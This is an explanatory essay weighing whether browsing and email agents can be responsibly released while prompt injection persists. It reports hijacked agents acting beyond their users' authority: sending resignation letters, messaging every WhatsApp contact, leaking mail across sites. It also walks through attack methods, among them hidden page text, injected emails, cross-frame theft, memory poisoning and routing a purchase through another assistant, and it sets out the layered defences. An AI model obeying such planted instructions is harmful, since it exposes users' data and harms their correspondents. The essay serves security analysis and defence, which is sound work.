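# Whether browsing and email agents can be responsibly released while prompt injection remains unsolved

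## What are browsing and email agents, and why is prompt injection called unsolved?

A browsing agent is an AI system that reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates for a user, often in a browser where the user is already logged in. An email agent reads a user's mailbox and can draft, send, move or delete messages. Both run on a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which takes in text and images and produces text. Software around the model turns some of that text into clicks, keystrokes and sent mail, so an agent's mistake can be an action taken in the user's name, not just a bad answer.

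Several large companies sell browsing agents. *BragJack Shows How Malicious Extensions Can Hijack AI Browser Agents* (Ofonagoro, 2026) covers the agents in Google's Chrome, Microsoft's Edge, Perplexity's Comet and Opera Neon, along with Claude in Chrome, an extension from the AI company Anthropic. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, launched Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent, in October 2025 and dropped it in August 2026. It now offers a similar agent through a desktop app and a Chrome extension. With these, ChatGPT can read a company's internal dashboard or fill out a form on a site where the user has already signed in, according to OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser*. Entrevue's *ChatGPT takes control of your Chrome tabs and abandons its own browser* (2026) adds that it can send messages and download files.

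Such an agent can access roughly what its user can. Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse* tells users that the agent has access to every site they do, including those they have signed in to. If the user agrees, Google's password manager will log the agent in to other sites without showing it the password. Claude in Chrome works partly from screenshots, and Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely* warns that anything visible in the tabs Claude is using becomes part of the conversation.

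Email agents handle a narrower range of tasks than browsing agents and often work with less supervision. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* suggests asking the agent to go through unread mail every morning at seven, summarise what matters, create tasks for anything that needs following up and archive the rest. Gemini Agent also drafts replies, and Google designed it to ask the user before sending them. OpenAI has gone further towards unattended work. Its *ChatGPT release notes* for September 2026 introduce "dots", agents that keep working between conversations in whatever apps the user connects. The two kinds of agent overlap, since a browsing agent with webmail open can do nearly everything an email agent can.

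### One attack, step by step

Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. An attacker targeting a browsing or email agent plants this text in untrusted content, meaning anything the agent reads that someone other than its user or operator may have written, such as an email, a calendar invitation, a shared document, a forum post, or a web page. The text can be invisible to people. Anthropic gives the example of a harmless-looking to-do list with invisible instructions for Claude to fetch the user's bank statements and paste them into the document.

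The best-known worked example comes from OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025). OpenAI had trained a language model to invent injections, rewarding it when they succeeded. This automated attacker could try out a draft on a simulation of the Atlas agent, study what the agent would have thought and done, and revise the draft before settling on a final version. One of the attacks it found goes like this:

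1. The attacker sends the user an email. Its text is meant for the agent, and directs it to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. The message sits in the inbox and does nothing.
2. Some time later the user asks the agent to draft an out-of-office reply.
3. The agent comes across the planted email in the course of that task and reads it.
4. It takes the email's text as an authoritative instruction.
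5. It sends the resignation to the chief executive, and never writes the out-of-office reply.

The mail service handled what looked like an ordinary message from a logged-in customer. The user hadn't clicked on anything suspicious, and the attacker hadn't stolen a password or exploited a browser flaw.

The demonstration shows that such an attack is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. OpenAI's attacker could read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders cannot, and OpenAI published no success rate. By the time of the announcement, OpenAI had already sent Atlas users a model trained to resist the new attacks. OpenAI wrote that it designs its agents to ask for confirmation before steps such as sending an email, but it described no such request in the demonstration, so it is unclear whether a real user would have had a chance to stop the letter. OpenAI has since retired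 Atlas, as its *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* confirms, but the attack mechanism remains because it depends on how language models take in text and hardly at all on the browser.

### Why it differs from an ordinary bug

Prompt injection resembles an older flaw in websites called SQL injection. Suppose a shop's website finds a customer's orders by sending its database a command in the language SQL, and the site's code pastes whatever a visitor types in the "name" box directly into that command. A visitor who types a quotation mark followed by his own command can then get the database to run it. Parameterised queries cure this flaw. The site first sends the command with a gap where the name should go, and the database determines the command's structure before the visitor's text fills the gap. The text therefore can't become a command. If a visitor types an order to delete everything, the database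 only searches for a customer with that name.

The software around a language model joins the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email into one string, without separating instructions from data. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this as F(p‖d), the model F applied to a prompt p followed by data d, and adds that nothing prevents an adversary from putting instructions into d. The software then splits the string into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model predicts the next token.

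In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, David C argues that the two attacks differ fundamentally. A database handles instructions and data differently, whereas a model processes both only to predict the "next token". Developers can mark off an email with tags, or train the model to rank its instructions above anything in the data that resembles one. He accepts that such measures make attacks harder, but the underlying technology still does not distinguish instructions from data, and he concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection.

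English has no equivalent of SQL's parameterised query, which keeps commands separate from data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why. SQL has a formal grammar, so a parser can tell a command from a value. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) proposed a formal definition of the separation between instructions and data and a way to estimate it from a model's outputs alone, then tested whether better prompts or further training would improve it. According to *Adaptive Evaluation*, current models keep no usable separation, and neither better prompts nor further training reliably produces one.

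Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, go further and claim a proof that no defence inside such a model can be perfect. Part of it is a formula. Take some piece of the model's internal state and let an ideal guesser say whether it came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If the two are equally likely beforehand, the guesser's lowest possible error rate is

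P = ½ (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two kinds of state lie: 0 if they are distributed identically, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the guesser is still wrong once in a hundred times. For individual words the overlap is certain, because the model starts from the same string of numbers for "send" whoever wrote it. That settles little, since the model goes on to combine each word with its context, and for those later states the three researchers assume an overlap and do not prove it. They add that a finite amount of training cannot certify correct behaviour across the endless ways of encoding one message. Their preprint is probably best taken as a careful statement of why nobody can offer a guarantee. It does not show that attacks must succeed often.

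Pant and colleagues exempt systems in which something outside the model decides which actions are allowed. For example, an ordinary program that blocks outgoing mail will still block it even if an email has completely fooled the model.

The NCSC's name for the problem builds on an old idea in computer security, the confused deputy, which is a program with privileges that someone without them tricks into using them on his behalf. In OpenAI's demonstration, the stranger could not send mail from the user's account, so he got the agent to send it for him. Programmers can usually fix a confused deputy by having it check on whose authority each request comes. A language model cannot make that check reliably, because the request and the evidence about who made it reach the model as the same kind of text. For this reason, David C calls it an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises spending effort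 on limiting the damage as well as on preventing the confusion.

Even a model that could perfectly tell instructions from data would still be vulnerable. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that hostile data can corrupt an agent's work without giving it any orders, for example through the details the agent passes to its tools. An agent paying an invoice could take the account number from a forged email and send the money to an attacker, even though it followed only its user's instructions.

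### Three meanings of "unsolved"

People who call prompt injection unsolved may mean any of three things, and anyone arguing for or against release will go wrong if they switch between these meanings.

People who call prompt injection unsolved may mean that nobody can guarantee an agent will resist it. OpenAI made this point when it wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as did Anthropic when it told users of Claude in Chrome that "the risk is not zero". In this sense, prompt injection would remain unsolved even if attackers fooled an agent only once in a billion attempts.

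People who call prompt injection unsolved may mean that attacks work against products already in use. Gulf News' *WhatsApp warning* reported a case from the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. Researchers at the security firm Zenity asked OpenAI's Atlas agent to sign up for a newsletter. The sign-up page contained hidden instructions to open the user's logged-in WhatsApp session and message every contact, and the agent followed them, inviting each contact to sign up too. The same agent would not complete a purchase on Amazon until the researchers had it ask Amazon's shopping assistant to place the order. Zenity counted more than 20 security issues across the browser products of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Perplexity, and rated Atlas the best protected of the tools it tested. Some of these findings may be out of date, because Zenity reported them to OpenAI in January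 and OpenAI replied that it had since strengthened its protections. But fixing a particular attack doesn't let a company guarantee protection against new ones.

People who call prompt injection unsolved may instead mean that the remaining risk is too high for a particular use. Whether it is too high depends as much on the use as on the technology. Anthropic sells Claude in Chrome for general browsing, but strongly advises in its help article against using it to manage bank accounts, legal documents, medical information or work accounts that hold sensitive data.

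An agent can be acceptable for a given job even though prompt injection is unsolved, in the sense that no defense is guaranteed to work. Consider an agent that compares kettle prices in a browser with no logins, saved card or personal files. Its model is as easy to confuse as any other, and a hostile page might take it over completely, but the user would only hear about the wrong kettle. Most people would accept that. If the same model is connected to a mailbox with permission to send, an attack could make it send a resignation letter, although nothing about the model has changed. An agent can also be unacceptable for a job in which one successful attack would be ruinous, even if nobody has yet found an attack that works.

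A company's admission that it may never fully solve prompt injection is not enough to show that releasing an agent is wrong. We also need to know how often attacks succeed, how much harm they do and who is harmed.

### What "responsibly" could demand

The most obvious requirement is that expected harm be low, at least relative to what users gain. Expected harm is roughly the number of tasks agents carry out, times the share in which an agent meets an injection, times the share of those injections that succeed, times the average loss. To use invented figures, if agents carried out ten million tasks a day, one task in 100,000 met an injection, and one injection in 100 succeeded, there would be one hijacking a day. But this calculation treats attacks as independent accidents, when an attacker who finds a message that works can send it to everyone at once. The same average could therefore come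 from a long quiet period followed by a day with a great many hijackings.

A second demand is that users understand the risks and consent to them. Companies do publish warnings. Google, for instance, states that its safeguards for Gemini in Chrome do not guarantee protection against all risks. But users may not read these warnings, or may not be able to judge the danger if they do. A user's consent also doesn't cover the other people an agent can affect. The recipients of Zenity's WhatsApp messages had not agreed to anything, nor have the people whose emails are in a mailbox that an agent reads.

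Anthropic tells users that they remain responsible for everything Claude does in the browser on their behalf, including purchases and published content, and Google takes the same position on unexpected purchases by Gemini. This is hard to justify when an attack uses text the user cannot see. After OpenAI compared prompt injection to the scams that people fall for, the technology site The Decoder argued in December 2025 that the comparison shifts responsibility onto users for a technical weakness that OpenAI should fix. A fair arrangement would presumably put more of the losses on whoever is best placed to prevent them, which is rarely the customer when the flaw is inside the model.

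Finally, a responsible company would be ready to withdraw the product, or cut back its powers, if evidence showed it was too risky. To do that, the company has to watch for attacks, have some idea beforehand of how many would be too many, and be able to switch features off quickly, even for people who have come to rely on them. The end of Atlas is not an example of such a withdrawal, because OpenAI's *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work* sent users who wanted an agent in their browser to the company's desktop app, which it recommended for "deeper agentic browser work".

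## How do the companies justify releasing them?

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Perplexity and Microsoft have each published accounts of how they deal with prompt injection, and none claims to have solved it. No single company gives a full argument for releasing agents anyway, but their statements overlap enough to reconstruct one.

### What each company has said

The earliest of these accounts, from July 2025, covers Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant for mail and documents rather than a browsing agent. Microsoft (2025) called prompt injection an "inherent risk" of modern language models. It wrote that it does not count on blocking every injection and tries to design its systems so that any that get through do not harm customers.

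OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, posted a statement on prompt injection the day after the company launched Atlas in October 2025. *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (Willison, 2025) reproduces most of it alongside objections from the programmer Simon Willison. Stuckey called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem" and expected adversaries to spend significant time and resources exploiting it. He wrote that OpenAI's long-term goal was an agent that users could trust as they would their most competent and security-aware colleague. For the time being, he recommended logged-in use mainly for narrow tasks on very trusted sites.

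A month later Anthropic opened its Chrome extension to everyone on its Max plan. It wrote that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem" and that even a 1% attack success rate per attempt represented "meaningful risk", but cited its improved defences as a reason for the wider release. In December, Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, called injection an "open challenge" and said Google aimed to make it "difficult and costly" for attackers to do harm. Two weeks later, in its post on hardening Atlas, OpenAI wrote that being clear-eyed about the trade-off between power and exposure "is part of building responsibly".

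The companies sounded more confident in 2026. Perplexity was still cautious in March, when it answered a request for information from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a lightly edited version of that answer, says that in computer security "there are no perfect solutions, only tradeoffs". When Anthropic later opened its extension to all paying customers, it said in *Claude in Chrome is generally available* that its defences "give us the confidence" to do so, though it added that injection remains a moving target. In August, Berschadski (2026), in *Future Mode Part 2*, presented Chrome's agent to businesses as a gain in productivity and described testing meant to make its defences "ironclad", but did not repeat Parker's remark that the problem is open.

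The argument that these statements share goes roughly as follows:

1. Prompt injection resembles the scams that people face online and, like them, will persist.
2. Layered defences make successful attacks rarer and costlier.
3. Some attacks, and some faults in the defences, come to light only in real use.
4. Users gain enough from agents to justify the risk that remains.
5. Users know about the risk and keep control of what the agent does.
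6. So it is responsible to release agents now and keep improving them.

### The comparison with scams

Anthropic compared prompt injection to phishing when it announced its pilot in August 2025, in a passage that Willison (2025) quoted in *Piloting Claude for Chrome*. Four months later, OpenAI compared it to scams and social engineering. The comparison makes waiting for a fix look pointless, since nobody proposes to abolish email because of phishing. A company could hold its agent back for a year if a fix were a year away, but if no fix is coming, waiting for one means never releasing the agent.

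The Decoder's *OpenAI admits prompt injection may never be fully solved* faults the comparison with scams for shifting responsibility onto users, and points out that people can learn to resist scams, whereas only OpenAI can fix its own model. That is a good objection to treating injection as the user's problem, but it does little against the claim that injection will persist, which many critics accept, including the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. If nobody can repair the flaw, that might be a reason to live with it or a reason to keep the software away from people's mailboxes, depending on how far the companies can reduce the danger by other means.

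### How the layers of defence work

Each company stacks several defences, hoping that one will stop what another misses. They act at different points in a task.

The innermost defence is the model's own training. Anthropic uses reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The company plants injections in simulated web pages and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply, even when the instructions look authoritative or urgent. Developers can also mark untrusted content before the model reads it. Microsoft's version, called Spotlighting, puts random markers around the text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes it, for example in base64, and tells the model never to obey text marked in this way. The model usually complies, but as Li and colleagues point out, it has only learned to respect the boundary between trusted and untrusted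 text, and nothing in the model enforces that boundary.

Classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, scan for injections. Anthropic's "probes" examine the content of pages and emails that Claude opens. If a probe detects a possible attack, Claude gets a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. Google's classifier runs alongside the main model and stops it from acting on content that seems designed to mislead it.

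Classifiers can raise far more false alarms than real ones because nearly everything an agent reads is harmless. Suppose, with invented figures, that agents read a million pages and ten contain injections. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless pages will raise about 10,000 false alarms for nine real ones. If each alarm stops the task, the agent becomes useless, and if each produces a warning, people will soon ignore the warnings. Harmless text can also resemble an attack. The Decoder reports that in Perplexity's tests, adding three prompt-like texts cut detection accuracy from 90% to 81%.

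Other checks examine what the agent is about to do. In Chrome, the model that plans the task reads web pages, so a hostile page can mislead it. Google therefore added a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which receives a description of the proposed action but not the raw page. It checks whether the action serves the user's goal, then approves or vetoes it. After a veto the planner tries again, and after repeated failures it can hand control back to the user. Anthropic's action classifier similarly compares each step with the original request. Both should be good at catching an agent that opens the user's mailbox when it is supposed to be buying a T-shirt. They are presumably worse at catching an attack that stays within the task, such as a forged account number on an invoice.

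Finally, the companies use fixed rules in ordinary code. A web address can carry stolen data to an attacker's server, so Chrome lets the agent open an address written by the model only if the address is known and public. Microsoft blocks a trick that hid data in the address of an image. Perplexity's examples include lists of permitted tools and limits on how often an agent can transfer money or delete files. Microsoft distinguishes these "deterministic" defences, which guarantee that a particular attack fails, from "probabilistic" ones, which only lower its chances. Li and colleagues consider at least one deterministic layer necessary. In *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a digest of more than 80 comments sent to NIST, Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) report that the security firms Elastic and CrowdStrike and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agree. But a rule stops only what its author thought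 to forbid, and an agent becomes less useful as rules restrict more of what it can do.

How much protection does stacking buy? If three defences each missed one attack in ten, and their misses were independent, only one attack in a thousand would get past all three:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

But the misses are unlikely to be independent when an adaptive attacker studies the defences and rewords the attack until it gets past all three. Keeping Chrome's critic away from web pages is one way to make its mistakes less like the planner's. Their mistakes may still be related, because the planner has read the hostile page and decides which actions the critic sees.

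Willison thinks layers like these give false comfort. In application security, he writes, "99% is a failing grade", because a motivated attacker will find the remaining 1%. The companies' best answer is that they don't need to stop every attacker if they can make most attacks not worth the effort. That argument has some force for criminals who want easy money from many victims. It is weaker for an attacker who wants one particular person's mail, and it fails if an attack that is hard to find works on everybody once found.

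Anthropic's own results show the risk of relying on a low attack success rate. In November 2025, it reported that about 1% of attempted attacks on its best model succeeded with safeguards on. In a later test with stronger attacks, the success rate against the same model, with safeguards from the time of the first report, was 16.7%. Newer models did far better in the later test, but future attacks may be stronger still.

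### OpenAI's attack-and-retrain loop

OpenAI responds to that worry by producing the stronger attacks itself, using the automated attacker that devised the resignation email. The attacker tries to make the target agent carry out harmful tasks, such as a bank transfer, which can take tens or even hundreds of steps. Rewards are therefore rare and come late, and OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning partly because it works well under those conditions.

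The simulator returns a full record of the target agent's reasoning and actions, because a pass or fail result would reveal little about why a draft didn't work. If the record shows, for example, that the agent noticed the planted instruction but dismissed it because it hadn't come from the user, the attacker can rewrite the text so that it seems to come from the user.

When the attacker model finds a new class of injection that works, OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to ignore such injections, concentrating on the attacks that currently succeed. Engineers also use records of the attacks to improve defences outside the agent's model, such as monitoring and the safety instructions placed in the agent's context. OpenAI can then test the improved agent against the attacker model, and can add techniques it sees real attackers using. The attacker model improves as language models improve.

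OpenAI reported that the loop had found strategies that its human testers and outside researchers had missed. According to The Decoder, the updated Atlas recognised the injected email in the resignation demonstration and asked the user what to do. OpenAI can also see the agent's private reasoning and has more computing power than most attackers.

OpenAI did not publish any measure of how well the retrained agent resists kinds of attack that were not in its training, which is what users most need to know. The loop can find only the attacks that OpenAI's own attacker can find, and outsiders can train attackers too. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at the security firm Aikido, told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, that such testing catches obvious failures but doesn't "change the underlying dynamic". He wants clearer limits on what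 agents may do and whose instructions they follow. A commentator on Stuckey's statement made a similar complaint in October, writing in mbgsec's *Dane Stuckey (OpenAI CISO) on prompt injection risks for ChatGPT Atlas* (2025) that companies can do a lot now "with engineering, not more training". OpenAI works on both engineering and training, and concedes that the nature of the problem makes deterministic guarantees "challenging". The loop probably shortens the useful life of each attack, but it doesn't show how many attacks are left.

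### Learning from real use

If internal testing can't find everything, that seems a good reason to learn from real users, but the companies don't all want to learn the same thing. Google partly wants to learn how its defences interfere with legitimate tasks. Parker wrote that it is hard to strike the right balance at the first attempt without seeing how users' tasks run into the guardrails, and Chrome began with a simplified version of its limits on which sites an agent can interact with. Anthropic and OpenAI also want to learn what attackers do. Anthropic adds successful attacks from real-world monitoring to the library it trains Claude on, and OpenAI watches for attacks across its whole user base.

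Yet companies can learn a good deal about attacks without exposing customers to them. Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to attack its Comet browser before launch. The firm's *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) describes four injection techniques that it used to extract private information from Gmail. OpenAI's main claim for its loop is that it finds attacks before anyone uses them, and the better it does this, the weaker the case for releasing agents to discover attacks.

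The companies could fairly reply that no laboratory can anticipate what millions of people will ask an agent to do. They could add that it is almost impossible to measure before release how often agents will encounter injections, because that depends on how many attackers find it worthwhile to try. Without knowing this rate, nobody can estimate the expected harm. This seems to me the strongest part of the companies' case, but it supports releasing agents to enough users to measure the rate, which may be far fewer than everyone.

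Willison likes that OpenAI can monitor all its users and shut down a new attack quickly, but adds that the attack would still be bad news for the first people it hits.

### Benefits, warnings and control

The companies mostly describe benefits for office work. Anthropic points to internal dashboards, old systems and suppliers' portals that have no other connection to Claude. Berschadski imagines a recruiter's agent that copies public profiles into a candidate database, and a finance team's agent that logs in to several billing sites to collect and reconcile invoices. Neither company estimates how much time this saves or compares the savings with expected losses, so readers have to trust that the gain is large enough.

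Some of the examples are also awkward. Nunzio Fiore, who runs Memori, an Italian company that builds agents for businesses, told the trade site Cybersecurity360 that attackers can put hostile text in an invoice. He warned that a model holding the password to a billing portal would be the most naive employee in the company. Chrome keeps saved passwords away from the model, but a hijacked agent doesn't need the password once it is logged in to the account.

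Eriksen doubts that the trade-off currently makes sense for everyday users. OpenAI in effect partly addresses this doubt by advising users to assign specific tasks, browse logged out where possible, and avoid broad orders such as "review my emails and take whatever action is needed". This lowers the risk but gives up some of the benefit. Sorting out a full inbox unattended is one of the more attractive things an agent could do, and Google's help pages suggest something close to it. The benefit seems easiest to defend for chores in a company's internal systems, where strangers write little of what the agent reads, and hardest for an agent that reads strangers' mail and can send replies.

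The last justification is that users know the risk and stay in control. When Atlas launched, OpenAI told users that its efforts "don't eliminate every risk" and that they should monitor the agent, in a passage Willison quoted. Atlas also had a Watch Mode, meant to pause the agent on sensitive sites whenever the user looked away from the tab. When Willison tried it on GitHub, where programmers store code, and on a banking site, the agent kept running after he switched to another application. This was one informal test in the product's first days, and OpenAI may not have classed those sites as sensitive. More broadly, Willison argues that security decisions are an unfair burden to place on almost any user. Stuckey had compared the situation with computer viruses in the early 2000s, when the public had to learn responsible use. Willison replied that the average person never learned it, and that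 phones did better because they tightly restrict what software can do.

Anthropic has since moved some of this burden off the user. Its extension originally needed approval for every action, but now the action classifier approves whatever it judges safe, unless the user switches this off. That may well be an improvement, since Li and colleagues warn that people who face frequent confirmation requests start approving them without reading. But a company that takes the decision away from users can no longer cite their control to justify the release, so the justification depends on how good the classifier is.

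### Who accepts the risk?

Firms routinely tolerate security flaws. When they can't remove one at a reasonable cost, someone with the authority to do so may accept the residual risk, which is the risk left after all defences. This is normally a decision about the firm's own losses. Li and colleagues describe the familiar case of desktop computers, which give people enough access to do considerable damage. Organisations have tolerated this because most people act in good faith, audits and punishment deter many of the rest, and humans work slowly. Those assumptions don't hold for agents. An agent works at machine speed, and Willison notes that it can't be held accountable, whereas a friend who borrows your browser has a friendship to lose.

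Customers stand to lose more from a given attack on a browsing or email agent than the company that released it. If Claude forwards a customer's mail to a thief, Anthropic might suffer some embarrassment or a lawsuit, but the customer loses the mail. Anthropic didn't state in either announcement what attack success rate would have made it hold back the release, so customers can't tell from the announcements how much risk the company considers acceptable.

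Business customers come closest to the normal case. On Anthropic's Enterprise plans, an administrator can limit the extension to approved sites, so someone with authority is at least weighing the firm's own risk, though that person may not be able to judge it. When Cybersecurity360 asked whether a business can verify a supplier's defences for itself, Fiore said that at some point it has to trust the supplier, as it does any other. He suggested that businesses ask for logs of every action, repeatable tests and independent certification, and trust only what they can revoke. Someone using an agent at home has little chance of getting such logs or tests.

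The user's correspondents have no say. Microsoft gives the example of a hijacked assistant that sends phishing links to the user's colleagues. The messages come from a genuine account, so they pass the usual checks for forged mail. In an example from Anthropic, an injected instruction makes the agent forward every email containing the word "confidential" to an outside address. The people who wrote those emails may never find out that an agent leaked them, and if they do, they may have trouble proving it. According to Fiore, an agent working in a user's logged-in session appears in other systems' records as the user, so an investigator can't tell which of them acted.

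Anyone you write to may fall for a phishing email and expose what you wrote, so a company could reply that correspondents have always run this sort of risk. But the agent adds a new way for those messages to be exposed, and the company chose to add it. People tolerate risks that others impose on them, such as those from traffic, usually when the risk is small and whoever causes the damage has to pay for it. Google offers researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating a serious breach of the security boundaries around Chrome's agent. In the statements discussed here, neither Google nor the other four companies offer anything to victims of such a breach.

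## Why do security researchers and analysts advise against them?

Most people who advise against browsing agents agree with the companies that prompt injection will persist and that layered defences make it rarer. They disagree with the companies about how much an agent should be able to access while injections still sometimes work.

### Agents undo the separation between websites

People can visit a site they don't trust while logged in to their bank because browsers enforce the same-origin policy, a rule dating from 1995 that stops one website from reading another's data. A page's origin is its scheme (such as https), host name and port number. When a script on one page requests data belonging to another, the browser compares the two origins and refuses unless all three parts match. The rule applies even when one site is embedded in a frame on another, as advertisements often are.

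A browsing agent gets around this check because it reads and types much as the user does. The policy was never meant to stop people from copying an account number from one tab into another. An agent can do the same copying, but a stranger can instruct it to do so through text that the agent reads.

*Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) tests how far seven products allow this: Atlas, Comet, Chrome with Gemini, Anthropic's Chrome extension, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI Mode and Brave's assistant Leo. The two University of Washington computer scientists built a set of test websites and, in early 2026, manually asked each agent what it could see and do there. They wanted to know what an attacker would gain from a successful injection, and didn't try to invent clever ones.

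In four of the seven (Atlas in its agent mode, Chrome, Anthropic's extension and Comet), the agent could both read a frame from another site and act on the page. Suppose a webmail page carries an advertisement with hidden text telling the agent to put a summary of everything it sees into the advertiser's form. When the user asks for a summary of the page, the agent reads the mail along with the advertisement and types the result into the form, which submits itself. The advertiser now has some of the user's mail, even though the browser kept the advertisement's own code from reading it.

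Roesner and Kohlbrenner got this kind of theft to work in Atlas in both directions, with a framed page stealing from the page around it and the surrounding page stealing from the frame. The first, which is the direction an advertisement would use, is more worrying because sites that hold secrets mostly refuse to appear inside other people's pages. Their simple injection attempts failed against Chrome, Comet and the extension, and one agent replied that it could not follow instructions embedded in web content. For those three products, they therefore showed only that the same-origin policy won't contain an injection if one gets past the model.

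Anthropic's extension worried the researchers most because it can run its own code inside a page, including in frames from other sites. Both the extension and Atlas's agent could also read passwords that the screen showed only as dots.

An agent's memory can also carry data between sites. Near the end of the tests, Comet could list all the animals that a fictional user called Alice liked, which it had collected from separate pages and past conversations. Without giving the agent any instructions, a phishing page could use this memory to plant a false phone number for the user's bank, which the agent might later repeat as fact.

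The safer products were safer largely because they did less. When the user clicked a button, Firefox sent the chatbot the text of the page, without even indicating whether the page had frames. Edge's Copilot could read several tabs at once but, at the time, could not click or type on a page. A product that gains those abilities would need to be tested again.

The paper ends by recommending that users avoid agentic browsers for now. On a web page about the study, Roesner and Kohlbrenner more mildly advise caution, especially with Anthropic's extension. In the University of Washington's announcement, Kohlbrenner said browser agents "aren't ready for the public", though they "may get there in time".

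Google, Microsoft and Brave discussed the findings with the two researchers. According to the university, OpenAI and Perplexity declined the report, and Anthropic and Firefox didn't respond. OpenAI's reason was that the researchers lacked a full end-to-end injection attack, but they describe a full proof of concept against Atlas. OpenAI and the researchers may partly disagree about what counts as an attack, since one of the tests was simply "please do what the page instructs". Gifts from Microsoft helped fund the work, and Edge did well, but that was because its agent could do so little. The researchers have published their test pages, so others can check the results.

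Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, measured how often agents carry data from one site to another. In each run of their benchmark, SOPBench, the agent first handles private details on one site, such as a bank or a pharmacy, and then does a harmless task on another, such as replying to a comment on Reddit. The second page contains an injected request for those details. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly those details into the second page. Most of the pages were synthetic lookalikes, so no real person's data leaked.

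The published counts for Atlas add up to 99 violations in 150 runs, or about two-thirds. Comet did about as badly with each of the three models tested. These figures are rough, because the researchers had to operate both products by hand and managed only three runs for each pairing of sites. They also don't measure how many real pages carry such injections. Still, the attacks were simple and written by people, with no automated search for better wording, and the tested version of Atlas ran GPT-5.5, which is newer than OpenAI's December 2025 hardening work.

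The team could run BrowserOS, an open-source agentic browser, 100 times for each pairing. With the model GPT-5.4, it broke the rule in a few per cent of runs for some pairings that ended on Reddit, and in every run for nearly all that ended on Google Forms. The Google Forms rate is probably so high because a form asking for personal details looks like any other form. BrowserOS also broke the rule with no attacker present. When the user asked it to summarise a page containing another site's frame and put the summary in a text box, it copied the frame's contents every time. This failure is narrow, since BrowserOS leaked nothing when it visited the two sites one after the other without an injection.

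The security firm Trail of Bits, which had audited Comet for Perplexity, offers a more general map of what can go wrong. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*, from January 2026, divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the AI company's servers, the sites the user visits, and the wider internet. Data can cross between them in four ways that cause trouble:

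- Injection: text from outside enters the conversation.
- Context in: private data from a site where the user is logged in enters the conversation.
- Reverse context in: the conversation changes something on the user's side, such as which account the browser is logged in to.
- Context out: data from the conversation leaves in a request to the internet.

Prompt injection alone can make an agent repeat falsehoods, and the firm got one to claim that Yuri Gagarin had walked on the Moon. If the agent can also send out what is in its context, an attacker can obtain the conversation. If it can fetch private data as well, an attacker can take data from any site where the user is logged in. In one test, the firm only had to send the victim a direct message on Instagram. When the user asked for a summary of recent messages, the agent collected contact names or snippets of other messages and sent them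 out. In another test, an injection quietly logged the user in to an attacker-controlled account, where the user might then type something private.

Trail of Bits doesn't name the products because their makers declined to coordinate disclosure, so outsiders can't check whether anyone has fixed the flaws. The firm compares the attacks to cross-site scripting and cross-site request forgery, two types of web attack that browser makers and developers spent years learning to contain. Its main proposal is to extend the same-origin policy to the agent. The agent could send requests anywhere until it had read a site, then only to that site, and nowhere once it had read a second, since nobody can tell which site influenced it.

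That rule would block most of the thefts described above. It would also block much of what people want an agent for, since an agent that had looked at both an airline's site and a hotel's site could not book with either. Trail of Bits thinks careful design could keep the rule flexible, but it lists the idea among measures that need more research.

### A low failure rate is not a boundary

Roesner and Kohlbrenner mainly object that the separation between sites in these products is only as strong as the agent's defences against injection. In Microsoft's terms, the same-origin policy is a deterministic defence, while an agent's resistance to injection is probabilistic. People would consider a conventional browser broken if it let any page read the user's bank tab one time in a hundred.

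Willison made a similar objection in August 2025, when Anthropic announced its pilot. Anthropic had reported that its mitigations cut the attack success rate over 123 test cases from 23.6% to 11.2% when the extension acted without asking the user. He called 11.2% "catastrophic" and wrote that he had trouble imagining how releasing such agents could be a good idea without completely reliable protection. Two days earlier he had written that the whole concept of an agentic browser extension was probably "fatally flawed". But he thought Anthropic's approach was the most open-eyed he had seen, and he disliked arguing against something that so many people plainly wanted.

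Newer models do much better than 11.2%, but the objection survives a good deal of improvement. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and an attacker makes n independent attempts, the chance that at least one works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has an 11.2% chance of success, an attacker needs six attempts for a better than even chance of succeeding at least once. At 1% the attacker needs 69 attempts, and at 0.1%, 693. Even 693 is not many, because an email costs almost nothing to send.

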